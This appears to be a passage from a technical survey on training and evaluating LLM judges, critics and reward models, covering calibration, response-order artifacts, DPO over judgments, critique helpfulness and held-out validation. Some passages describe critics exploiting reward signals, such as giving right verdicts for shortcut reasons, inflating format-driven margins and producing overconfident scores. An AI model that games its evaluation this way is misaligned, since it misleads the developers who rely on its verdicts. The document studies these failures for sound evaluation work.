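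The resulting curve provably approaches the true frequencies as the sample grows, provided that those frequencies rise with confidence. Dimitriadis and colleagues also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve could deviate from it by chance. Brümmer and du Preez (2013) prove in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* that the same curve is the best order-preserving correction under every regular proper scoring rule, so a developer doesn't have to choose a rule. The proof covers only the sample used to fit the curve. In the five-verdict example, the curve would assign a probability of 100% based on two cases, which would be a poor correction for new verdicts.

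The most serious problem with calibration error is that it does not measure discrimination, which is whether a judge is more confident in its correct verdicts than in its wrong ones. Better binning does not solve this. A judge that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which verdicts to check.

### The order of the responses

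Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first. If a developer computes σ(chosen reward − rejected reward) and treats it as the probability that the first response wins, the forecast event happens every time. The observed win rate is then 100% in every bin, so ECE equals one minus the average probability given to the chosen response, and a critic can lower it by exaggerating its confidence.

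The moderate and scaled-up critics from the section on scoring rules are both right on three quarters of the pairs, but the scaled-up one has margins four times as large and is badly overconfident.

| Critic | ECE, chosen response always first | ECE, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Scaled-up | 0.26 | 0.23 |

With a fixed order, the overconfident critic appears to be the better calibrated of the two.

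This happens in published work. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) notes that its dataset always puts the preferred item second, so the label is always 1 and its reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids the problem by counting every pair in both orders, with opposite labels. This takes no extra computation for a reward model, because swapping the responses only changes the sign of the margin. A developer using a judge can randomize the order of each pair. The developer can also avoid the problem by recording the judge's confidence in the response it favored and whether that response was the right one, as in the table of 200 verdicts.

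When the order of the responses is random, the first one wins half the time, so a critic that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated but has no skill. A DPO critic usually starts this way, because all its margins are zero before the first update. Its true calibration error can then only stay at zero or rise, even while it learns to judge.

*RewardUQ* tested several methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including one based on the implicit reward, on Qwen3 models trained on UltraFeedback and evaluated on RewardBench. The methods had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 with both the 0.6-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter models, but the smaller model's probabilities clustered around 50%, a difference that ECE alone would not reveal.

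### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every margin by the same positive number T. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out pairs. For the scaled-up critic, whose margins are all 4 or −4, the best T is 3.64. Dividing by 3.64 shrinks the margins to 1.10 or −1.10, the ideal size for a critic that is right 75% of the time. Log loss falls from 1.02 to 0.56, and calibration error falls from 0.23 to zero.

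This rescaling changes no verdict and leaves the critic's accuracy and AUC as they were.

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) combined the verdicts of 38 judges on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs with objectively correct answers, into one probability per pair. Temperature scaling cut the log loss from 1.219 to 0.545 without changing the order of the probabilities. On another benchmark, RewardBench 2, log loss fell from 0.560 to 0.363 while accuracy stayed at 84.2%.

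Since a single constant can produce gains this large, improved calibration alone is not evidence of a better critic. It may still be useful, for instance if the developer sends every verdict below 80% confidence to a person.

Other corrections can change verdicts. In *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2026) train regression models that use the judge's written rationale as well as its score, and report better results than the original judges on four datasets. Because the rationale contains information that the score lacks, such a correction can improve discrimination. Accuracy or AUC is needed to check whether it does.

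Calibration and accuracy often go together across critics. Thies and colleagues computed the calibration error of reward models on RewardBench 2 and found that the better calibrated ones tended to rank higher on the leaderboard. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Part of it may be arithmetic, because if two overconfident critics are equally confident, the less accurate one has a larger gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The correlation was strong but not perfect, so calibration can't replace a test of accuracy.

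### Training with a Brier-score reward

Damani and colleagues tried to make a model's stated confidence more accurate during training. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model answers a question, analyzes its own uncertainty and states a confidence. It earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then loses the squared difference between its confidence and that score. As explained in the section on scoring rules, the point for correctness removes the incentive to give a wrong answer on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough reward for correctness removes this incentive under any bounded proper scoring rule. It fails under log loss, whose penalty has no limit.

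They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for correctness only, then tried other ways of getting a confidence for that model's answers. The models act as critics of their own answers. AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

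| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness reward, answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Correctness reward, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
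| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

RLCR improved discrimination as well as calibration. The stated confidences of the model trained only for correctness did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, while RLCR reached an AUC of 0.69 with almost the same accuracy. But most of the gain in Brier score came from calibration. A model that was right 63% of the time and always stated 63% would score 0.23, close to RLCR's 0.21.

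ECE and AUC can rank critics very differently. The probe had a fairly low ECE but barely separated right from wrong answers, while the token probabilities had a very poor ECE and the highest AUC in the table. A developer who chose by ECE would discard the token probabilities, the most informative signal, even though their miscalibration is easier to fix than the probe's failure to separate right from wrong answers. Similarly, in the mathematics experiments, RLCR and a separate classifier both had an ECE of 0.10, but their AUCs were 0.67 and 0.78.

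On six datasets that the models had not trained on, RLCR's AUC was 0.68, but its ECE rose to 0.21. The model trained for correctness still had a much higher ECE of 0.46, which was also worse than the untrained model's 0.40. The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. On HotpotQA, asking the correctness-trained model for such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas RLCR without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09.

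Damani and colleagues also ran a check that needs no labels. When a model gives several conflicting answers to one question, at most one can be right, so its confidences in them should add up to no more than 100%. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded 100% on unfamiliar datasets.

### Evidence that such training can fail

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, report that training on a proper scoring rule degrades calibration in practice. Their task was to forecast the winner of an American football game in progress. They attribute the degradation to the noise in single-game results, since a team with a 70% chance of winning still loses three times in ten, and to training updates that corrupted the reasoning the model wrote before its forecast.

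Their remedy replaces the result of the single game with the share of past games won from a similar position, and excludes the written reasoning from the updates. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the calibration of the betting market when it forecast without written reasoning. It was also better calibrated than an untuned frontier model, but the two had the same Brier score. Since the Brier score combines calibration with resolution, the frontier model was probably better at telling likely wins from unlikely ones. The remedy improved the small model's calibration, but this comparison doesn't show that it improved resolution.

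This failure doesn't always occur. Turtel and colleagues also rewarded forecasts on single outcomes, and calibration error fell in all five of their main runs. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), which trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a Brier reward, also reports better calibration. Noisy outcomes alone therefore can't explain the failure. A developer who trains a critic this way should measure calibration before and after training, rather than rely on the theory that the best possible forecaster would be calibrated.

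### Probes that estimate a judge's confidence

Radharapu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether each judge's verdicts were right, without changing the judges. A probe takes the judge's internal state at the last token as input, and its training loss is the Brier score. The training data were about 23,000 response pairs, some labeled by human preference and some by correctness. They compared the probes with stated confidence and with agreement across ten samples, for eight judges. The figures below are the ECE for one of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned as a judge. The probe was not trained on the last two datasets.

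| Dataset | Stated confidence | Agreement across samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness pairs | 0.213 | 0.260 | 0.069 |
| Human preference pairs | 0.188 | 0.311 | 0.066 |
| JudgeBench | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.135 |
| RewardBench | 0.007 | 0.078 | 0.190 |

The probe used about a tenth of the compute that sampling needs and was far better calibrated on three datasets, but far worse on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that RewardBench is easy, so a judge whose stated confidence is always near 100% is usually right and appears well calibrated. On the harder JudgeBench, the same constant high confidence gave this judge an ECE of 0.263. Calibration therefore depends on the set of cases as well as the critic, and a critic that appears well calibrated on easy pairs may not be on difficult ones.

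The probes changed no verdicts, so they did not help the judges pick the better response. They may have separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, since verdicts with high probe confidence were more often right than those with high stated confidence. But the probes also gave high confidence to fewer verdicts. Any more cautious scale would raise accuracy among the verdicts above a fixed confidence threshold, even if it ranked all the verdicts in the same order. A fairer test would compare the accuracy of the most confident 20% of verdicts under each method.

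### Judges that are wrong more often than right

A judge that is right on 30% of pairs is as informative as one that is right on 70%, because a user who knows its accuracy can reverse its verdicts. Li proves a version of this for panels of judges. If the judges' errors are independent and their accuracies are known, the best combined verdict weights each judge's vote by log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the judge's accuracy. The weight is negative below 50%, which reverses the vote. Each judge also lowers an upper bound on the panel's error rate by a factor that depends only on (2p − 1)², which is the same for 30% as for 70%. Reversing the verdicts of a judge that is below 50% improves discrimination, which temperature scaling cannot do because it never reverses a verdict.

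In practice, the developer has to estimate the accuracies from labeled pairs. Showing that a judge with 30% accuracy is two standard errors below chance takes about 20 labels. Two of the judges in Li's experiments had accuracies of 41% and 45%, which would require about 120 and 400 labels. These judges are also of little use, since one with 45% accuracy is no more useful than one with 55%. Li recommends removing judges that are reliably below chance, although the theorem implies reversing their judgments.

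Li's main experiments appear to confirm that weak judges help, though the results are hard to trust. On RewardBench 2, a calibrated panel of all 174 reward models had a log loss of 0.006, against 0.013 for the five most accurate. On JudgeBench, however, the same kind of calibration raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote on held-out pairs from 70.4% to 100%. Adjusting the panel's combined score should not be able to reveal which of its verdicts were wrong. The most likely explanation is that the correct response always had the same label, so the correction learned to predict that label every time. Temperature scaling treats both orders of a pair alike, so it avoids this problem, and the figures given for it earlier are still sound.

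Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, study how much of a panel's information a developer can learn from a limited number of labels. The most flexible method estimates a separate probability for every combination of verdicts, so seven judges with two possible verdicts each require 128 estimates. With a pool of seven judges on four datasets, simpler methods that weight or average the judges' verdicts had a lower squared error in 16 of 20 comparisons, 11 of them statistically clear. The flexible method did better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on the combination of six judges' verdicts. Its error fell from 0.224 to 0.061, but only once the labels covered all the combinations.

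## Critics that write verdicts and critiques

Training a critic that writes text changes the length, format and tone of that text, so the logged metrics can improve because the critic judges better or merely because it writes differently.

### Three ways to train a judge

The simplest method is to fine-tune a language model on written judgments. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe a family of judges built largely this way. For response pairs with a known winner, they had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write several judgments. Each judgment covered the user's request and the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before giving a verdict. They kept only the judgments with the right verdict, a filter called rejection sampling.

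Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token the same weight, so the verdict contributes little to the loss in a judgment of several hundred tokens. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second loss term that applies only to the verdict token. The best version of this term penalizes the judge until the right verdict's log-probability is 10 nats above the alternatives'. This raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average score on four benchmarks from 69.9 to 72.1, though almost two thirds of the gain came from a single benchmark. The loss also pushes the verdict's probability above 99.99% regardless of how often the judge is right, so that probability is a poor measure of confidence.

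The second method is DPO on pairs of judgments. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys several ways to build the pairs. If the right verdict is known, the developer can choose a judgment that reaches it and reject one that doesn't. Otherwise the developer can take a majority vote among several judgments or use a meta-judge, a model that evaluates judgments. In one of the surveyed systems, the meta-judge favored longer judgments, and the developers had to correct for this.

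The third method is reinforcement learning. The judge writes several judgments of the same case, and training makes those with the right verdict more likely. Zhang and colleagues derive their verdict term from this method, but they simplify the formula by treating the reward as if it depended only on the verdict token. Full reinforcement learning also adjusts the reasoning that leads to the verdict.

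### What a DPO margin over judgments measures

When DPO trains a judge, the margin compares two judgment texts, not the two responses being judged. Any difference between the texts can make the margin grow.

Suppose a judge writes half of its judgments as lists and half as prose, and is right 70% of the time in either format. In the training pairs, every chosen judgment is a list with the right verdict, and every rejected one is prose with the wrong verdict. Training could make either right verdicts or lists more likely. The table shows each change separately, with β at 0.1.

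| Change during training | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Margin | Loss | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts rise from 70% to 90% | +0.25 | −1.10 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 90% |
| Prose falls from 50% to one in a million | +0.69 | −13.12 | 1.38 | 0.22 | 70% |

The change of format produces a margin ten times as large as the real improvement does, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. To get the same margin from its verdicts alone, the judge would have to be wrong less than once in a million judgments. Reward accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because it is 100% in both. If both judgments in a pair reach the right verdict, the margin measures only a preference between two ways of explaining it.

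*Critique-RL* reports results for SuperCorrect, a method that trains a smaller model with DPO, using a stronger model's texts as chosen and the smaller model's own texts as rejected. On grade-school math problems, the resulting critic judged 62.2% of answers correctly, compared with 76.3% for a critic trained with ordinary fine-tuning. According to the paper, the smaller model's texts were probably often no worse than the stronger model's, so the labels indicated which model had written a text rather than whether it was right.

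### Verdict, reason and usefulness

Suppose a program has an error in its last loop. A critic that calls the program wrong has discriminated correctly. If it also points to the loop, it has the right reason. If a programmer fixes the program by following the critique, the critique was helpful.

Developers measure discrimination by comparing verdicts with known answers. To check a critic's reasons, they compare its critique with flaws people have listed or with an error someone inserted on purpose. To measure helpfulness, they have a model revise its answer using the critique and test whether the new answer is better.

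A critic can give accurate verdicts but write critiques that make answers worse. RISE-Judge, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained with DPO, scores 88.2% on RewardBench, compared with 79.7% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. But when Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B revise its answers using RISE-Judge's critiques, the answers' average score on three chat benchmarks fell from 50.3 to 48.2. With critiques from CompassJudger-2, the average rose to 52.3.

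### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges give the same reasons as human experts. They took preference data in which experts had explained their choices, then used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points. The judge under test listed five reasons, and another model matched each to at most one expert point. Their metric, rationale consistency, is the average share of expert points matched.

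In one of their examples, the user wants ads of at most 100 characters for a product named "Tips". OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both picked the response that the expert preferred. o3's critique matched three of the expert's four points, and it included the fact that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini's critique matched none of the four points, praising the preferred response's emojis and a heading that announced ads of under 100 characters, without checking the ads' length.

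Wang and colleagues then trained judges by reinforcement learning with two rewards. One depended only on the verdict, and the other multiplied the verdict reward by a score for matching the experts' reasons.

| Judge | Rationale consistency, general data | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

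The verdict reward rose almost identically in both runs, so it did not show how the judges differed. Under the verdict-only reward, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other grew from 18% to 62%. On new cases from JudgeBench, the larger judge trained on both rewards scored 82.0%, compared with 75.7% for the same-size judge trained only on the verdict reward.

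The paper calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to models that hide their aims. Nothing in these experiments suggests hidden aims, and "shortcut learning" describes the problem better. On the paper's measure, a judge gets no credit for a real flaw that the expert missed, and the reasons it writes may not be what produced its verdict. The second judge was trained on this measure, so its large gain on general data is partly to be expected, and its gain on creative writing was small.

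A critic's reasons can also be tested without expert explanations. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) has a model answer a question correctly but support the answer with a false explanation. The evaluator must decide whether both the answer and the reasoning are correct, so an evaluator that checks only the final answer will fail.

### Two-stage training in Critique-RL

In *Critique-RL*, an actor model answers a problem, the critic comments on the answer and gives a verdict, and the actor revises. The researchers first rewarded the critic only for the results of the revision. Two such rewards made the critic too cautious, so the actor spoiled fewer right answers but fixed few wrong ones. A third made the critic too aggressive by giving 1 point for a corrected answer and only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right. In each case, the critic got better at recognizing either right answers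 or wrong ones, and worse at the other.

To solve this, they rewarded only correct verdicts in Stage I. In Stage II, they rewarded correct revisions, but kept a smaller reward for verdicts and penalized the critic for moving away from its Stage I version. The next table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen critic on MATH, a set of competition problems. Without a critic, the actor solved 36.9% of them.

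| Point in training | Verdicts right | Revised answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Stage I, step 300 | 75.7% | 44.9% |
| End of Stage I, step 500 | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Stage II, step 300 | 82.5% | 47.0% |
| End of Stage II, step 500 | 82.8% | 48.6% |

During the first 300 steps, verdict accuracy rose by nine points, while the actor's revised answers improved by less than one point. A developer who logged only the actor's results could have concluded that the critic was learning almost nothing.

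The researchers also removed parts of the method, with these results on MATH and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

| Version | MATH verdicts | MATH revisions | AQuA verdicts | AQuA revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% | 69.9% | 56.7% |
| Stage I only | 78.7% | 45.9% | 68.2% | 54.7% |
| Stage II only | 79.7% | 47.6% | 66.5% | 53.9% |
| Both, but Stage II without verdict reward or penalty | 77.7% | 47.3% | 61.6% | 53.5% |

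The last row shows that helpfulness can improve while discrimination gets worse. Compared with stopping after Stage I, this version improved MATH revisions by 1.4 points, while verdict accuracy fell by one point. On AQuA, verdict accuracy fell by almost seven points. The differences in AQuA revisions are less certain, because the test set has only 254 questions and the largest difference is eight questions.

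### Why verdict accuracy needs balanced cases

Another experiment in the same paper shows that plain verdict accuracy can be misleading. With a stronger actor, three rival critics gave the right verdict on 83% to 85% of answers to MATH problems, but on only 21% to 24% of answers to TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions. The actor was right on 84.6% of the MATH problems and 21.6% of the TheoremQA questions, so a critic that approved every answer would have had those same verdict accuracies. The rivals may therefore have had almost no ability to spot errors on either set.

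The Critique-RL critic scored 93.0% and 51.1%. Critique-RL correctly describes the second figure as double the rivals' performance, but a critic that rejected every TheoremQA answer would have scored 78%.

The solution is to compute accuracy separately for good and bad answers and give both equal weight. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, do this for critics of web pages. Their model writes a page from a list of requirements. It then acts as critic, reading the code without running it, and states which requirements the page meets and how to repair the rest. Finally it rewrites the page. Tests in a real browser establish which requirements the page actually met, and the critic's discrimination is

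D = share of failed requirements it flagged + share of met requirements it approved − 1.

A critic that approves everything scores 0, as does one that flags everything, and a perfect critic scores 1. (If a page fails every requirement or meets them all, the formula uses the one available share, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and a critic that always gives the same verdict can then score 1.)

### Discrimination and helpfulness during critic training

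Meng and colleagues define helpfulness, H, as the average browser-test score of three rewritten pages minus the score of the original draft. They plot D and H throughout training. The critic's reward was D for the first 15 updates and H + 0.2D after that. The table compares this schedule with others by the scores of rewritten pages on two benchmarks.

| Critic's reward | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
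| No critic, model rewrites anyway | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Discrimination only | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Discrimination first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

The staged schedule did best on both benchmarks, in line with Critique-RL. But on WebRise, the model did nearly as well with no critique, and it did worse with two of the four critics than without one. The table has no error bars, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

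The same model writes the critique and the new page, so H can rise because the critiques improve or because the model gets better at rewriting. To separate these causes, Meng and colleagues paired critics from three points in training with page writers from the same three points. Later critics led to better pages for every writer, which is stronger evidence than a rising H curve that the critiques improved.

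They also found two critiques that gave the same verdict but led to different results. Both reviewed the same draft of a petition page, correctly reported that signing was broken, and had a D of 0.75. One traced the fault to code that treated opening the petition as signing it, and the rewritten page worked. The other suggested changing how the dialog closes, and signing was still broken after the model made that change.

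A revision can fail even when the critique is correct. On another page, two critiques gave the same correct advice, but the model followed it in only one of the rewrites. Averaging over several revisions per critique, as H does, reduces this noise.

### Critiques people prefer and critiques that help

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to train critics for tasks from dialogue to code. The first was DPO on pairs of critiques, with a language model choosing the better critique in each pair. In the second, called RCO, an actor wrote five revisions for each critique, and the critique's reward was the share of revisions that a judge preferred to the original answer. The judge saw each comparison in both orders.

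These are the results for critics based on Llama 3 8B. The second column is the share of revisions that GPT-4 preferred to the original answer, and the third is the actors' accuracy on MATH after revision. Neither method trained the critic directly for RewardBench's pairwise choices.

| Critic | Revision preferred | MATH after revision | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.8% | 25.4% | 69.7% |
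| DPO on critiques | 72.9% | 21.9% | 65.6% |
| RCO | 84.3% | 32.3% | 77.6% |

DPO made this critic worse on all three measures. Across the five models Yu and colleagues trained, DPO lowered RewardBench accuracy for two and raised it for three, while RCO raised it for all five. Training for helpfulness can therefore also improve discrimination, but the early Critique-RL experiments show that it doesn't always.

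Human raters then preferred RCO's critiques to the DPO critic's by a net 8.5 percentage points, and to those of an untrained 70-billion-parameter model by 50.5 points. But when they compared the revised answers, RCO led both by about 20 points. Raters liked the DPO critic's critiques much more than the large model's, but those critiques didn't lead to better revisions. Raters found the DPO critic's critiques thorough but often vague about what to change.

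### Whether the critique or the second attempt helped

An actor may improve its answer only because it gets another try. On TheoremQA, the actor's accuracy rose from 21.6% to between 29.0% and 29.8% with the three rival critics, even though their verdicts were no better than approving everything. It reached 30.4% with the Critique-RL critic, which was far better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, actors that revised without a critique reached 22.9% on MATH, slightly more than with the DPO critic.

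Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, argue that a critic can help a model much stronger than itself. On a set of 60 competition problems, their weak critic solved 40% and the strong model solved 71.7%. With the weak critic's comments, the strong model solved 75.0%, a gain of only two problems.

On an instruction-following test, the researchers counted a prompt as solved if any of 16 answers was correct. The strong model solved 77.8% of prompts alone and 90.8% with critiques. When the researchers deliberately reused a harmful critique wherever they could find one, the model still solved 88.0%. Some prompts may have had no harmful critique to reuse, but the result suggests that much of the gain came simply from revising. Having the model revise without a critique would settle this, but the comparison doesn't include that condition.

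### Bugs found and bugs invented

The trade-off between finding errors and inventing them was already central to OpenAI's CriticGPT study of 2024. McAleese and colleagues needed programs with known errors, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Contractors also ranked critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and then trained CriticGPT with that model, as in ordinary RLHF.

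Inserting bugs made the ratings more reliable, because raters agreed more often when they had a description of the bug. They agreed less on code without an inserted bug, and training on those ratings produced worse critics.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. Longer critiques caught more bugs, but they also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints. The researchers could control this balance after training by sampling 28 critiques for each program and picking the one with the highest sum of reward-model score and a bonus for each passage it criticized. A larger bonus selected longer critiques.

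A higher catch rate alone doesn't show that a critic has improved, since a developer can raise it by changing the bonus. The critic has improved if it finds more bugs at the same rate of false alarms. People working with CriticGPT came close to this, catching about as many bugs as the model alone while reporting fewer imaginary ones.

In a later post about its code reviewer, OpenAI describes CriticGPT as unsuitable for deployment and reports the same trade-off. Instructions to the new reviewer can range from reporting only problems that are certain and critical to reporting as many findings as possible. GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the whole code repository, found more real bugs than GPT-5 and made fewer spurious comments.

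False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose a critic flags 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. If half of all answers are bad, 10% of its flags are false alarms. If only 5% of answers are bad, about two thirds of its flags are false alarms.

### Consistency when the answers swap places

Unlike an explicit reward model, a judge that compares two responses may favor whichever comes first. Developers test for this by showing the judge every pair in both orders and counting how often it picks the same response.

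| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Verdict changes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-sensitive | 60% | 10% | 30% | 75% |
| Stable | 75% | 25% | 0% | 75% |

Average accuracy is the same for both judges, but the first one's errors are easier to handle. The developer can treat every changed verdict as a tie or send it to a person, and the remaining verdicts are right 86% of the time. The stable judge has no changed verdicts to flag its errors. Consistency alone therefore doesn't measure skill. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent. The share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders is more informative, because a judge can't reach 100% through a position habit or a stable bias alone.

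A verdict can also change because the judge samples its text at random. Running the judge twice on the same order shows how much of the inconsistency is not caused by position.

Written reasoning makes verdicts more consistent for some judges but not others. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained their reasoning before the verdict with the same judges giving only a verdict. On difficult cases, a weaker Qwen model was much less consistent without the explanation, while DeepSeek-V3 was as consistent or slightly more so.

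### Reading the log of a text-writing critic

The mean training reward is a poor guide because it usually reflects more than the critic's judgment. In Meng and colleagues' system, a critique that the software can't parse gets the lowest possible reward. Suppose that reward is −1, a fifth of critiques can't be parsed at first, and the rest have an average D of 0.3. The mean reward then rises from 0.04 to 0.30 once the critic has learned the format, even if its judgment hasn't improved. Format compliance is worth logging to catch software problems, but in many runs it reaches 100% early and isn't informative after that.

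Critique length is just as ambiguous. Among Meng and colleagues' fully trained critics, pages revised after the longest critiques scored 54.0 on WebRise, and those revised after the shortest scored 38.5. With the other critic rewards, the link between length and score was weak or irregular. The researchers didn't control length, so the longer critiques may have gone to pages that were easier to repair.

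A developer learns more from verdict accuracy on held-out cases, with good and bad answers weighted equally and the false-alarm rate shown separately. For judges that compare two responses, the log should also include the share of pairs they judge correctly in both presentation orders.

Agreement between the critique and the verdict is also worth checking. One way is to remove the verdict, have a person or another model infer it from the critique, and compare the inferred verdict with the original. This would catch the problem Wang and colleagues found when they rewarded a judge only for matching the experts' reasons, and it learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. It would miss the problem with the judge they rewarded only for its verdicts, whose one-sided praise agreed with those verdicts but gave no real grounds for them.

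## How to validate a judge on held-out cases

Held-out accuracy shows how well a judge does only on the kinds of cases in the test set. The developer should therefore first decide which cases the judge will face in use: who writes the prompts, which models write the responses, how often those responses contain errors, and how close in quality they usually are. It's best to write this down before training, because a developer who has already seen results can too easily choose the cases where the judge does well.

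### Splitting by prompt and by writer

When several pairs share a prompt, choosing test pairs at random can put the same prompt in both the training set and the test set. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) made 1,220 preference pairs from only 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question appears with six different sets of retrieved passages and with answers from four models. The critic should prefer answers that the passages support, and refusals when the passages don't contain the answer. A random split would have put nearly every question in both sets, so the researchers kept all pairs from one question in the same set.

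It also matters which models wrote the responses, because a critic may learn a model's habits if that model wrote text for both the training and held-out sets. Franzone and colleagues found that response length often revealed the label, so they had Ministral-8B, an open-weight model, balance the lengths by rewriting one response in many of the training and test pairs. After training, a critic's accuracy on the 156 legal test pairs rose from 56.4% to 91.7%, but part of this gain may come from recognizing rewritten text. On 500 questions about US housing law, which Ministral had not rewritten, a critic from the same study improved from 54.2% to 70.4%. The smaller gain may be due to the absence of rewritten text, the different legal system, or both.

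### A development set and a final test set

Developers use held-out scores to make many choices, such as which learning rate to use and which checkpoint to keep. They need one set of held-out cases for these choices and another that they use only once, at the end.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts which of ten language-model judges will agree with human experts on a given text, then averages the scores of the most reliable ones. The researchers used 60% of the data for training and 20% for choosing settings such as the number of judges, and held out the last 20% for the final evaluation. All three parts contain data from the same sources, so the final score measures how well the system handles new cases from familiar datasets, not how well it handles new datasets.

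Even a locked test set can't validate a judge that was already trained on its contents, a problem called contamination. The developer can search the judge's own training data for test prompts, including reworded ones, but usually can't search the underlying language model's pretraining data, which may include public benchmarks and their answers. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models design machine-learning experiments, avoids contamination by not releasing its tasks. To check for it, a developer can write a few hundred new, unpublished cases and see whether the judge does much worse on them than on public cases of similar difficulty.

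### Baselines

The developer should run the untrained model on the same cases, along with trivial rules such as "pick the longer response". On the yes-or-no housing-law questions, for example, the untrained critic scored 54.2%, slightly above chance, by choosing "Yes" almost every time. It was right on 100% of the questions where the answer was yes and 0.3% of the others, so always answering "Yes" would have done equally well. After training, the two figures were 60.7% and 74.2%, which shows that the critic had begun to distinguish between the two kinds of question.

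### The shelf life of a trained judge

Developers replace their models every few months, so a judge soon has to grade responses unlike those it was trained on. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges grade responses from newer models, responses from older models, and responses to unseen questions.

The test questions have known answers and come from DeepScaleR, which has 40,000 competition-level math problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 multiple-choice questions from many fields. Nine language models answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, four models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the other five 42% to 50%. The weaker group stands in for older models and the stronger group for newer ones, although one weak model was released after two of the strong ones. Each test pair contains a right and a wrong answer from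 the same model, so a judge can't rely on differences in style between models.

Singh and colleagues trained three language models as judges, using judgments written by GPT-4o. They trained each model in three ways (ordinary fine-tuning, DPO and a combination of the two), which makes nine judges for each group of responses. Each test set had 2,500 pairs, and a judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the right answer in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives averages for DeepScaleR questions that the judges had not seen in training.

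| Judge | Older models' responses | Newer models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Trained on older models' responses | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained on newer models' responses | 53.4% | 55.0% |

All nine judges trained on older responses did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Untrained judges also did worse on the newer responses, by about the same amount on average, and training on older responses improved accuracy by about 19 points on both test sets. The newer responses were therefore probably just harder to judge, although Singh and colleagues conclude that judges trained on older responses struggle with stronger models.

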